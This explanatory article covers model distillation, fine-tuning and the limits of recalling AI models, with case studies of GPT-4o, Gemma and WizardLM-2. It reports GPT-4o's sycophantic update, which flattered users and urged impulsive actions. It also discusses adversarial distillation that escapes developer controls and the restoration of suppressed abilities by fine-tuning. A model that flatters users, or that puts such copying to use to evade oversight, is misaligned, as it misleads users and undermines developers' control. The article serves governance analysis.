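# Why recalling an AI model does not recall its copies: distillation, further training and control after release

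## Models, distillation and fine-tuning

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Engineers have used it for more than a decade to make small, cheap models from large, expensive ones. A company can also use it to reproduce abilities that another company paid to develop. This complicates a recall, in which a developer or government takes a model already in use out of service, because the recall does not remove models that other people trained on its outputs. Those are separate models on separate machines, and their holders can keep training them.

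### Weights

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The computation is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers in it that training adjusts are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes them as "the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs". A large model has hundreds of billions of weights.

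A model's abilities lie almost entirely in its weights, because the rest of the program is short and generic. Loading a different weight file into the same code produces a different model, and loading random numbers produces gibberish. A developer can withdraw the tools that a product adds around the model, such as search and filters, but the model's knowledge of chemistry or French is not stored separately where the developer could withdraw it. Anyone who has the weight file and enough hardware has the model's abilities.

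Developers release models in two ways. With a served model, the user sends a prompt over the internet to the developer's machines and gets text back. The developer keeps the weights, so it can log requests, filter them or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, and the developer has none of these controls over the copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the existing copies cannot all be rolled back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. The gap's small size matters for distillation because a copier can start with a strong open-weight model and train it on the outputs of somebody else's model.

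### Fine-tuning

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, which teaches it language and general knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of tasks. It has two main forms.

Supervised fine-tuning works from examples. Somebody collects prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of each answer. Write yₙ for the n-th token of an answer, cₙ for its context (the prompt plus the answer's first n − 1 tokens), and Q(yₙ | cₙ) for the probability that the model in training gives to that token in that context. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is

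L = − Σₙ log Q(yₙ | cₙ)

summed over the tokens of the answer and averaged over the examples. It is zero if the model gives every token probability 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches 0.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model generates its own attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a software system for this kind of training, divides the loop into three stages: the model generates attempts, the trainer updates the weights from the scored attempts, and the new weights go back to the machines that generate the next batch. The reward can come from a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known numerical answer. A reward from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. Many algorithms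 compare attempts at the same prompt, so a prompt on which every attempt earns the same reward gives no training signal. If the check is pass-or-fail, these algorithms can improve the model only when some of its attempts already pass.

The reward in reinforcement learning also carries little information. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares the process to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns the result only at the end and isn't told which move lost the game.

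Fine-tuning another developer's large model is ordinary engineering for anyone who has the weights. RadixArk demonstrated its system by using 64 GPUs to run reinforcement learning on GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from another developer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the existing weights and trains only a small number of added ones.

### Three forms of distillation

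The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who compressed groups of neural networks into single ones in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They thought the habit of identifying a model's knowledge with its particular weights had held the idea back. They preferred to see that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a different set of weights can reproduce. A model's abilities lie in its weights, but its outputs carry enough information to train another model to produce a similar mapping. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) also observes that a network's output probabilities, as well as its weights, encode what it learned in training.

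Researchers call the model that supplies the outputs the "teacher" and the model trained on them the "student". "Source" is a better word than "teacher" here, because that model's developer may not have agreed to the distillation. Once trained, the student is a distilled copy of the source.

**Matching the source's probabilities.** Let P(v) be the probability that the source gives to token v at some position, and Q(v) the student's probability for the same token. The usual measure of how far apart the two are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

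KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: because P(v) weights each term, the student pays most for neglecting tokens that the source favours. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, write the loss as this divergence averaged over the N positions of a text, and then over a fixed set of texts:

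L = average over texts of (1/N) Σₙ KL( P(· | cₙ) ‖ Q(· | cₙ) )

where the dot stands for the whole list of probabilities in context cₙ.

The student is trained to match the whole list of probabilities, even though only one token gets used, because the probabilities of the wrong answers show how the source generalises. Hinton and colleagues trained a student on a larger network's probabilities for handwritten digits and left out every image of a 3. After they corrected one number, the student's learned bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

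This form requires the most access, because the copier needs the source's full probabilities at every position. In practice, that means having the weights or the owner's cooperation. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) also describes transferring and storing this much data as a substantial burden. Because P and Q must cover the same tokens, the two models normally need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

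**Training on text the source generated.** Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced this form of distillation for machine translation. They used the source to translate a set of sentences, kept the highest-scoring translation it found for each, and trained the student on those translations. The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, L = − Σₙ log Q(yₙ | cₙ), but the source generated y.

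Training on only the source's top translation beat probability matching on one of the two language pairs tested and roughly equalled it on the other, even though in the German–English measurements that translation held, on average, only 1.3% of the source's total probability. Sampling the source's texts at random instead has a cleaner justification. Thinking Machines Lab explains that the samples are an unbiased estimate of the source's probabilities, so training on them has the same target as probability matching.

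The copier needs only the text that a served model returns to any customer. The two models can also use different tokenizers. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training on the source's responses as the mainstream practice when the models come from different families.

The text can include a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that many models now write before an answer. In eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* (2026), Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, compares learning from traces to doing mathematics homework with a book that works through each step, which teaches far more than one that prints only the answers. A trace can be useful in this way even if it doesn't faithfully record the model's internal computation.

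**On-policy distillation.** A student trained only on the source's text has practised only in situations that the source gets into. In use it makes a mistake that the source would not have made, and every later token then builds on a context unlike anything in its training. The remedy that Agarwal and colleagues proposed is to let the student write and have the source score each token. In the version most common today, the loss is

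L = average over the student's texts of Σₙ [ log Q(yₙ | cₙ) − log P(yₙ | cₙ) ]

where the student wrote y. Averaged over the tokens that the student might pick, the bracket equals KL(Q ‖ P), the earlier divergence with its two sides swapped. In the chess comparison, this is a coach who grades every move of the student's own games. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it. They also describe an intermediate version that compares the two models on the student's few most probable tokens.

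The access requirement falls between the other two. The copier needs the source's probability for each token the student wrote, which a plain chat window does not return, but not the full list of probabilities. The two models must again normally share a tokenizer. Niu and colleagues avoid this requirement by dividing the text into the shortest stretches whose boundaries coincide under both tokenizers and matching the total log-probability of each stretch. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a variant that needs only text, in which another model learns to tell the source's writing from the student's and its output is used as the score.

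The forms differ in when they need the source, too. A file of the source's texts, or of its stored probabilities, stays usable for as long as somebody keeps the file. On-policy distillation needs the source running throughout, because the student keeps writing new text. But its loop is the loop of reinforcement learning with a different signal, and Agarwal and colleagues give an objective that blends the two:

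(1 − α) × reward − α × divergence from the source

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the student only imitates. At α = 0 the source has dropped out of the formula, and what remains is ordinary reinforcement learning.

### One update by hand

For example, given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and a vocabulary of three tokens, the source might assign the highest probability to the right answer and the student to a popular wrong one.

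| Token | Source, P | Student before, Q | Push, P − Q | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.50 | 0.35 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.39 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.26 |

With natural logarithms, the loss before the update is

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) = 0.877 − 0.183 − 0.110 = 0.584

The model computes a raw score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Hinton and colleagues showed that the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is simply Q − P (at the ordinary softmax setting, a temperature of 1). Training moves against the slope, so with a step size of 1 each score changes by P − Q. That multiplies the student's old probabilities by e^0.5, e^−0.3 and e^−0.2, giving 0.330, 0.370 and 0.246. Dividing by their sum, 0.946,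 gives the last column. The loss is now 0.258, less than half of what it was, though the student still slightly prefers Sydney. (Real training changes the weights that produce the scores, in much smaller steps and over a great many positions at once.)

Now suppose the copier sees only text, and the source has written "Canberra". The target becomes 1 for Canberra and 0 for the rest. The loss is −log 0.2 = 1.609, and the pushes are +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. One update lifts Canberra to 0.46 and cuts the loss to 0.780. These pushes are larger than those in the table, but the source will sometimes write "Sydney" or "Melbourne" instead. Weighting the three cases by the source's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives average pushes of exactly +0.50, −0.30 and −0.20. A copier that sees only text therefore gets the same pushes on average, but with more noise, so it needs more examples.

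In on-policy distillation, the student would most often generate "Sydney" and receive a signal of log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.92, which makes that token less likely next time. If it generated "Canberra" instead, the signal would be +1.25.

### Exact copies, distilled copies and permission

Distillation does not copy the source model's weight files. An exact copy is a duplicate of those files, with the same numbers and therefore the same abilities, and a person can get one through a download, a leak or theft. A distilled copy has its own weights, often far fewer of them. It behaves like the source only to the extent that training made it similar, and its weight file need not resemble the source's.

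The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation happens within a company, or under a permissive licence for an open-source model, and may use the source model's internal probabilities or activations. According to the Forum, adversarial distillation often involves covert or indirect access by malicious actors who have only the source model's outputs, and often breaks the developer's terms of use.

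These definitions don't cover every case. A business that pays a developer for the right to train on a closed model's outputs has permission but meets neither condition of the first definition. A student who breaks the terms of use for a class project would not usually be called a malicious actor. Permission is the only reliable part of the distinction, and the other conditions describe typical cases.

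The Frontier Model Forum's main worry is that adversarial copies reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. Whether a copy was authorised makes no technical difference to a recall, though. Distillation uses the same loss functions with or without a licence, and either way it produces a model that runs without the source, so recalling the source does not stop the copy from running.

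## What a recall reaches and what it leaves

A developer can take an AI model out of use in several ways, and news coverage tends to call them all "pulling" the model. These methods differ in what they leave running, so anyone judging a recall first has to find out what the developer did.

### Six ways to stop a model

In a withdrawal, unlike a recall, the developer only stops supplying the model, whatever happens to the copies it has already supplied.

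For a served model, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, because nobody can use the model once the developer stops answering requests. A developer can also close a model to new customers while still serving existing ones, which is a withdrawal but not a recall. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it in a minute by taking down the download page, but to recall it, the developer would have to get everyone who downloaded the file to stop running it.

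A suspension stops the service but leaves open the possibility of restarting it, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. A rollback returns an earlier version of the model to service under the same name, so customers may notice a change in behaviour but no gap. Retirement is the planned end of an old model, usually after a successor arrives, and may have nothing to do with safety. Deletion of weights destroys the developer's own weight file. A developer can take any of the other five actions and keep the file, which it often needs to investigate what went wrong or to bring the model back.

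Developers and journalists use these words loosely, and the law gives some of them narrower meanings.

### Five things to check

A model in use can leave something behind in five places. The first two are the public service, where customers send prompts to the running model, and the developer's own weight file. The third is any copy of that file held by other people, because the developer released it or somebody leaked or stole it. The fourth is the outputs that customers save in chat histories, documents and datasets, and the fifth is any model that people have trained on those outputs.

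| Act | Public service | Developer's weights | Weights held by others | Outputs saved by others | Models trained on those outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Ends, at least for new customers | Developer keeps them | No new downloads from the developer; existing copies still run | No effect | No effect |
| Suspension | Stops for a time | Developer keeps them | No effect | No effect | No effect |
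| Rollback | Continues on an earlier version | Developer can keep both versions | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Retirement | Ends | Developer can keep them | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Recall | Ends | Developer can keep them | Stops only if the holders cooperate | No effect | No effect |
| Deletion of weights | Ends | Gone | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Each row describes the act on its own. A developer can take further steps, such as asking a website to take down a file, and a court may be able to order more.

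The differences in the table come from who controls the machines. A developer that hosts a model can log requests and cut customers off. It can also update its safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, as Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain are writing about open weights, but the developer has no more control over a distilled copy on someone else's computer, and may not even know it exists.

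### Three cases

**GPT-4o, April 2025.** OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, a model it served in ChatGPT, is an unusually clear example of a rollback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI had missed this before launch. Its automated evaluations and small user trials looked good, and it released the update even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

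By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. This altered the model's behaviour without changing its weights. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version overnight and that paying users were due to get it later on 29 April.

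Both measures worked because OpenAI controlled the service. But this was not a recall of GPT-4o. By OpenAI's count it had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT in about a year, so "GPT-4o" was the name of a series of versions, and the company took one of them out and put another back. Nor did the rollback do anything about the conversations that users had saved while the update was live. Anyone who had trained a model on them would have copied some of the flattery too, and would still have it. (This is hypothetical. Four days of flattery is an odd thing to want to copy.)

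In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update but could not have reversed this release. Casper and colleagues accept, however, that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it.

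**Gemma, from October 2025.** Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had fabricated news stories about her. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* reports that on 31 October 2025 Google announced it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its web tool for developers. Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking the model factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Gemma remained available through the API, which lets other software call the model.

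Google had withdrawn Gemma from one part of the public service. That suited its stated purpose, since someone who types a question into a web page is unlikely to set up a language model at home when the page disappears. Blackburn (2025) wanted more, and objected in a letter to Google's chief executive on 19 November that the model "has not been contained", because developers had already exported the weights and built them into hundreds of applications. She was the complainant, and she gives no source for her numbers, including a claim that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but she was right that the removal did not reach the weights.

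Google may have stopped serving Gemma 3 while continuing to give away its weights. In August 2026, Google's Hugging Face repository *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf* still included instructions for running the model on one's own computer. In the first half of 2026, users complained in *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that requests for Gemma 3 had begun to fail while Gemma 4 still worked. This is weak evidence that Google ended the service, because it consists of users' reports without a statement from Google.

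Google does restrict some of these downloads. Users must request access before they can load another Gemma 3 version, according to a reply to chanduyadav023 in *Request*, a discussion on that version's page. Google could close off access and end new downloads from that page, but everyone who already had the file would keep it.

Microsoft took down the weights of WizardLM-2 after one of its research teams released the model on 15 April 2024. The team's announcement, under the name WizardLM, presented three models and pointed readers to the weights in Microsoft's own collection. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft deleted the model a few hours after its release. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) quotes the team's apology of 16 April for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step in Microsoft's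 release process.

In the few hours before the model was withdrawn, several people downloaded it, and they later uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub. OctoAI, a commercial host, also kept the model running and invited developers to try it in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, published after the withdrawal. In July 2026, more than two years later, one of the re-uploads was still available, and its Hugging Face page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, listed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Automated systems can fetch the same file many times, so this figure doesn't show how many people downloaded it.

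The case is weaker evidence about what a determined developer could do. Microsoft had skipped a test but had not announced that the model was dangerous, and neither OctoAI nor Android Authority mentions any request to take the other copies down. A company that believed its model was helping people to build weapons would presumably push the hosts harder, but it would still have no way to delete a copy on a private disk.

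### The argument that distilled copies persist

GPT-4o shows what a developer can do with its own service, and the other two cases concern exact copies. The claim about distilled copies rests on a short argument:

1. A distilled copy's abilities lie in its own weights.
2. A distilled copy runs without the source.
3. A recall acts only on the source and on access to it.
4. Therefore a recall leaves the copied capability in place.

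Distillation changes the student model's own weights, so the student keeps its abilities even if the source model is taken down. The same is true of further training. WizardLM-2's makers produced it by further training Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B, and the WizardLM-2 file would still work if Mistral AI withdrew Mixtral.

Some products seem to have a model's abilities but stop working when it is recalled, because they forward questions to the model and have not copied it. A company can put its own name and design on a program that sends every question to the source model and passes back the answer. A recall shuts that program off at once. In a mixed product, a small model handles easy questions and forwards the hard ones to the source. After a recall, such a product keeps whatever the small model can do and loses the rest. An outsider may be unable to tell these arrangements apart while the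 source is running, but a recall shows the difference, since any ability a product loses with the source was never in its own weights.

A copier who uses low-rank adaptation may store only the small set of added weights, which are useless without the starting model. The copy does not depend on the source, however, so if the starting model is open-weight and the copier has downloaded it, the copy will still work after the source is recalled.

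The source model appears only in the formulas for training, so a finished student runs without it. This follows from the formulas themselves, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

A recall can limit a copier who hasn't finished. Suppose a copier plans to collect a million answers from a served model and has 400,000 when the developer recalls it. The copier can still train on those 400,000, but loses the answers not yet requested, which may cover whole subjects, and any improvements the developer would have made to the source later. A recall disrupts on-policy distillation more, because it stops the training immediately and leaves the student with the weights from its last update. The copier can then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning or switch to a different source.

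A recall sets back a copier who hasn't finished copying the source model, and how much depends on how far ahead of the alternatives the source was. If a rival's model is nearly as good, the copier loses little more than some time. If the source was the only model that could do a certain task, the copier may have no other model to learn it from. In both cases the recall limits how much more the copier can take from the source, but it doesn't remove anything the student model has already learned.

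**What a recall acts on.** This premise is weak because it is true by definition. A developer or government that recalls a model can take other steps the same day, such as asking the companies that host copies to remove them.

Such a request can succeed because many people who use large models depend on hosts. The WizardLM-2 model that OctoAI offered has 141 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 282 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. If every host removed a model of that size, most casual users would lose access to it. Sometimes the host is the source model's own developer. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without handing over the weights, so the resulting copy runs on the developer's machines. Toh and Jain point out that a provider can detect and cut off abuse of such a service. The provider could switch off a distilled copy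 hosted there just as easily.

A removal request requires more than a recall, because the developer has to know that the copy exists, convince the host that it derives from the source, and find the host willing or obliged to act. Convincing the host is easy for an exact copy, because anyone can compare the two files, but much harder for a distilled copy, which has different weights. Names are not a reliable guide either. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 on its service as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", although it openly told readers which model that was. If the copier has kept the weight file, removal by one host ends only that host's service, and the copier can take the file to another host or to private machines.

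The conclusion therefore needs a condition. A recall leaves copied capability in place if someone beyond the developer's reach holds the copy's weights and wants to keep using them. With that condition, the argument is sound but limited, because it doesn't establish how much capability was copied. If a student model learned little from the source, a recall that fails to reach it leaves little copied capability in place.

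### What a recall does achieve

A recall ends live use of a served model for every customer and every product that forwards questions to it. Most users have no access to a copy, so for them the model is gone. If the danger comes from the number of people using the model, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery, stopping the service removes most of the danger.

Ending the service also stops anyone from collecting new outputs through it, but it doesn't end all new copying. A saved file of outputs can train a second student model as easily as the first, and its holder can pass it on. A distilled copy can also be the source for further copies. Anyone who has the source model's weights can generate as much new text as they like and read the model's full probabilities. Other people already had Gemma's weights, so ending the service did almost nothing to prevent distillation.

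A quick recall does more to prevent distillation than downloading. One download gives someone the whole model, so a few hours were enough for copies of WizardLM-2 to get out. A distiller who has access only to a served model must collect answers one request at a time, and after a few hours may have too few to be useful. A developer that recalls a served model in its first days can therefore prevent a good deal of copying. After a year of heavy use, anyone who wanted a large collection of outputs has had time to make one.

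Finally, a recall gives the developer a chance to repair the service. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. Its customers get such repairs automatically, but a distilled copy does not. If it picked up the fault that led to the recall, it will keep that fault until its holder notices and trains it out, and the holder may not consider it a fault.

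## How much capability a distilled copy holds

Distilled copies vary widely in how much they learn from their source. In published experiments, distillation has closed most of the gap between some student models' scores and their source's on a given test, left other students' scores unchanged and lowered a few.

### Gap recovered

A copier can report a copy's score as a share of the source's. Suppose that on some test the starting model (the model that the copier trains on the source's outputs) scores 40, the source scores 80 and the finished copy scores 64. The copy has 80% of the source's score, which sounds like a nearly complete copy. But the starting model had 50% of it before the copier collected a single answer. A better measure subtracts what was there already:

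gap recovered = (copy's score − starting model's score) / (source's score − starting model's score)

In this example, the result is (64 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.6. A value of 0 means distillation made no difference, and 1 means the copy matches the source on that test. A value above 1 means the copy scores higher than the source, and a value below 0 means the training made the starting model worse.

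The copy's score of 64 is the relevant figure for judging what it can do, regardless of where the ability came from. Judging a recall also requires the gap recovered, because the starting model would score 40 even if nobody had ever built the source.

The measured capability of a distilled copy depends heavily on the test. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, into the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and Google's Gemma-3-12B into Gemma-3-4B. The table shows how much of the gap between student and source was recovered, calculated from their published accuracies for on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model (the student) generates text and the larger one (the source) scores each token.

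| Test | Qwen starting model | Qwen source | Qwen copy | Gap recovered, Qwen | Gap recovered, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath level 4 (mathematics) | 52.6% | 62.5% | 50.2% | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| BigMath level 5 (harder mathematics) | 27.0% | 39.4% | 25.9% | −0.09 | 0.22 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 74.4% | 83.7% | 74.0% | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 29.7% | 65.5% | 45.7% | 0.45 | 0.26 |
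| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 13.5% | 32.1% | 19.7% | 0.33 | −0.11 |

The Qwen copy's MMLU-Pro result alone would suggest that the copying had half worked, but its mathematics results alone would suggest that it had failed. The Gemma copy did best on mathematics and lost ground on SuperGPQA, so academic knowledge does not always copy better than mathematics.

The formula also gives misleading results when the starting model is already as good as the source. On Vicuna, a set of open-ended questions that another model marks, Gemma-3-4B started at 0.991, while its source scored 0.989. The copy fell to 0.815. The gap recovered is then −0.176 / −0.002 = 88, even though the copy had become much worse. The gap recovered is therefore hard to interpret without the three scores used to calculate it.

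Distilled copies can recover more capability than these results show. Zhan and colleagues ran them as baselines for their own method, which first retrains the source model to be easier to learn from. With that source, the Qwen copy recovered 0.90 of the original gap on level 4 mathematics and 0.70 on MMLU-Pro. An outsider copying a served model can't retrain it, so the higher scores are better evidence of what a company can do with its own models.

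### Style and ability

Researchers at first doubted that imitation transfers much ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on a stronger model's outputs copied its style more than its ability. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) cites that work for the more cautious claim that imitating outputs does not necessarily recover the capabilities behind them.

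The early result is unsurprising given how distillation works. The training loss adds up the error on every token of an answer, and most tokens in a chatbot's answer are phrasing and layout, which hardly change from one answer to the next. The training data therefore repeats the source's style thousands of times but contains any particular fact perhaps once.

Reasoning traces gave people copying a model something better to imitate. The steps in a trace, such as setting up an equation or checking a special case, recur across problems much as phrasing does.

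In their own experiment, Tang and Yen had Qwen3-32B answer 16,364 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) with step-by-step reasoning. They used only the correct answers to train three smaller models: Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B from Mistral AI and Granite-4.1-8B from IBM. All three improved on MMLU-Pro questions that were not in the training data, including those on subjects outside STEM.

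In a version of the experiment where Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the answers before training, accuracy on unseen STEM questions rose by 21 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 10 for Ministral-8B and 3 for Granite, though Granite's gain was not statistically significant. Granite still scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B when both were trained on the original answers (62% against 55%), so it probably gained less because it had less room to improve.

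Most of the students' scores changed little on two other tests: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. The students had something to learn on GPQA-Diamond, where the source answers 57% of the questions correctly. They had acquired real but narrow ability, so it is now too strong to say that imitation copies only style. Tang and Yen did not set out to compare traces with bare answers, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the written steps.

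### When distillation stops helping

A copier usually has other training data too, and the more it has, the less the source model may add. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* using Tulu 3, a collection of 939,000 instructions with responses. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on the collection and used it as the source for student models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. For comparison, they trained the same student models on the same examples with ordinary fine-tuning.

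Distillation scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning when there were fewer than 80,000 examples, by up to 5 points at 10,000. With all 939,000 examples, the 8-billion-weight student averaged 51.57 over five tests after ordinary fine-tuning and 51.52 after distillation, while the source scored 66.41. Liu and colleagues started the distillation from the fine-tuned student, so distillation recovered none of the 14.84-point gap between that student and the source.

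Their explanation is that the source had little to add because it and the student had been trained on the same examples. To test this, they replaced the source with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had trained on a much larger and more varied body of material. The student's average rose by about 4 points, even with the full collection. But the explanation is incomplete, because the original source was still 15 points ahead of a student that had supposedly absorbed most of its knowledge. Much of that gap is probably due to the student's size, since it had about a ninth as many weights.

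The gap also varied by test. The distilled student scored 10 points below its source on InFoBench, which checks whether a response meets each part of an instruction, and 22 points below it on MMLU-Pro. The student that had never learned from the source showed almost the same pattern, so distillation probably doesn't explain it, even though it resembles the earlier finding about style and ability. A small model seems to match a large one more closely in following instructions than in knowledge, however it is trained.

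The result with the stronger source matters most for a recall. Distillation transferred some capability when the source had knowledge that the copier's own data lacked. A source with rare abilities is therefore the most worth copying, and it is also the one people would most want to recall successfully.

### Distillation traps

Distillation can also fail for technical reasons. Zhan and colleagues compared student and source models from the Qwen and Gemma families token by token and identified five such reasons, which they call distillation traps.

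If a student learns from the source's full list of probabilities, much of its training can go into matching numbers that have no bearing on the task. The source gives a little probability to common tokens, such as "the" or a comma, almost everywhere, whether or not they fit. The student's probabilities for these tokens differ slightly from the source's, and over a whole vocabulary the differences add up until they dominate the loss.

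Useful information is also unevenly spread. In a mathematical solution, the student and the source agree on most tokens, and the student needs to learn from the few points where the reasoning could branch. A loss that treats all positions alike can miss those points. Scoring only the tokens that the student wrote has a different drawback, because it discards the source's probabilities for every alternative. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment, such probabilities let the student recognise a digit it had never seen.

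A copier who wants the on-policy loss but has only a file of the source's texts has to correct for the student not having written them. The correction weights each text by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. That ratio is a product over hundreds of tokens, so it can be almost zero or extremely large. In Zhan and colleagues' measurements, some of the resulting estimates were effectively zero and others were close to 100 billion.

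The last problem is that the source can rate wrong answers above right ones. Zhan and colleagues had each student write 16 attempts at every question and compared the loss on the right and wrong attempts. For the Qwen student on level 4 mathematics, the wrong attempt had the lower loss on about 35% of questions, so training would have favoured it. On SuperGPQA the figure was 60% with the 8-billion-weight source and 66% with a source four times as large.

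To see how copies fail, researchers examined students of source models that they had deliberately trained to be hard to learn from. Some students confidently invented facts, and others repeated the same phrase endlessly. Others reached the right answer, then switched to a wrong one while checking it. When the source models continued from the same half-finished solutions, they kept the right answer 89–95% of the time. Because these sources were made hard to learn from, we can't tell from these examples how often ordinary copies fail in these ways.

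Ordinary copies can lose ability, however. When Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to match the probabilities of a source model that was better at mathematics, its accuracy on level 4 mathematics fell from 52.6% to 46.5%. One plausible explanation is that a student picks up the source's way of laying out its reasoning and reasons less well that way than in its own. If so, a little training on answers the student wrote before distillation could restore much of what it lost. A poor score straight after distillation may therefore understate what the copy will be able to do after further training.

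### What the source shows and what it can do

A source model's outputs show only part of what it can do. Its developer may have trained it to refuse certain questions, or applied unlearning, which is training meant to remove a particular ability. The weights may still support the ability afterwards, and someone with an exact copy can often bring it back with a little fine-tuning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether the ability can be brought back as easily in a distilled copy.

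Researchers trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained another of the same design on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. They did the same with a model that started from random weights. Finally, they fine-tuned the English-only model and the two models trained to match it on Korean for 500 steps, and measured how fast each learned.

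The bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly. The model that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Before the fine-tuning, the two students' outputs had been indistinguishable. Lee and colleagues got the same result in arithmetic, with addition and subtraction in place of English, and multiplication and division in place of Korean.

They then tried a more realistic source, using three existing unlearning methods to suppress the bilingual model's Korean and distilling the suppressed model into one with random weights. The new model relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model. The effect was weaker where the suppression had been poor. In arithmetic, one method left the source with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and nearly 7% on multiplication and division, and the model distilled from it was less resistant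 to relearning.

Lee and colleagues also built starting points in between, by mixing random noise into the suppressed model's weights:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise

where β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 the student inherits everything, and it inherits less as α rises. The more damage they did before distilling, the harder it was to bring the ability back. At its strongest setting the method matched a model trained from scratch on filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing cost.

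*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal follow-up by the paper's lead author, argues that a network doesn't store an ability in a separate place. The same weights also support many other things, so training on outputs can suppress the ability while leaving its underlying structure intact. A student that starts with fresh weights never builds that structure, because it doesn't need it to reproduce the source's outputs.

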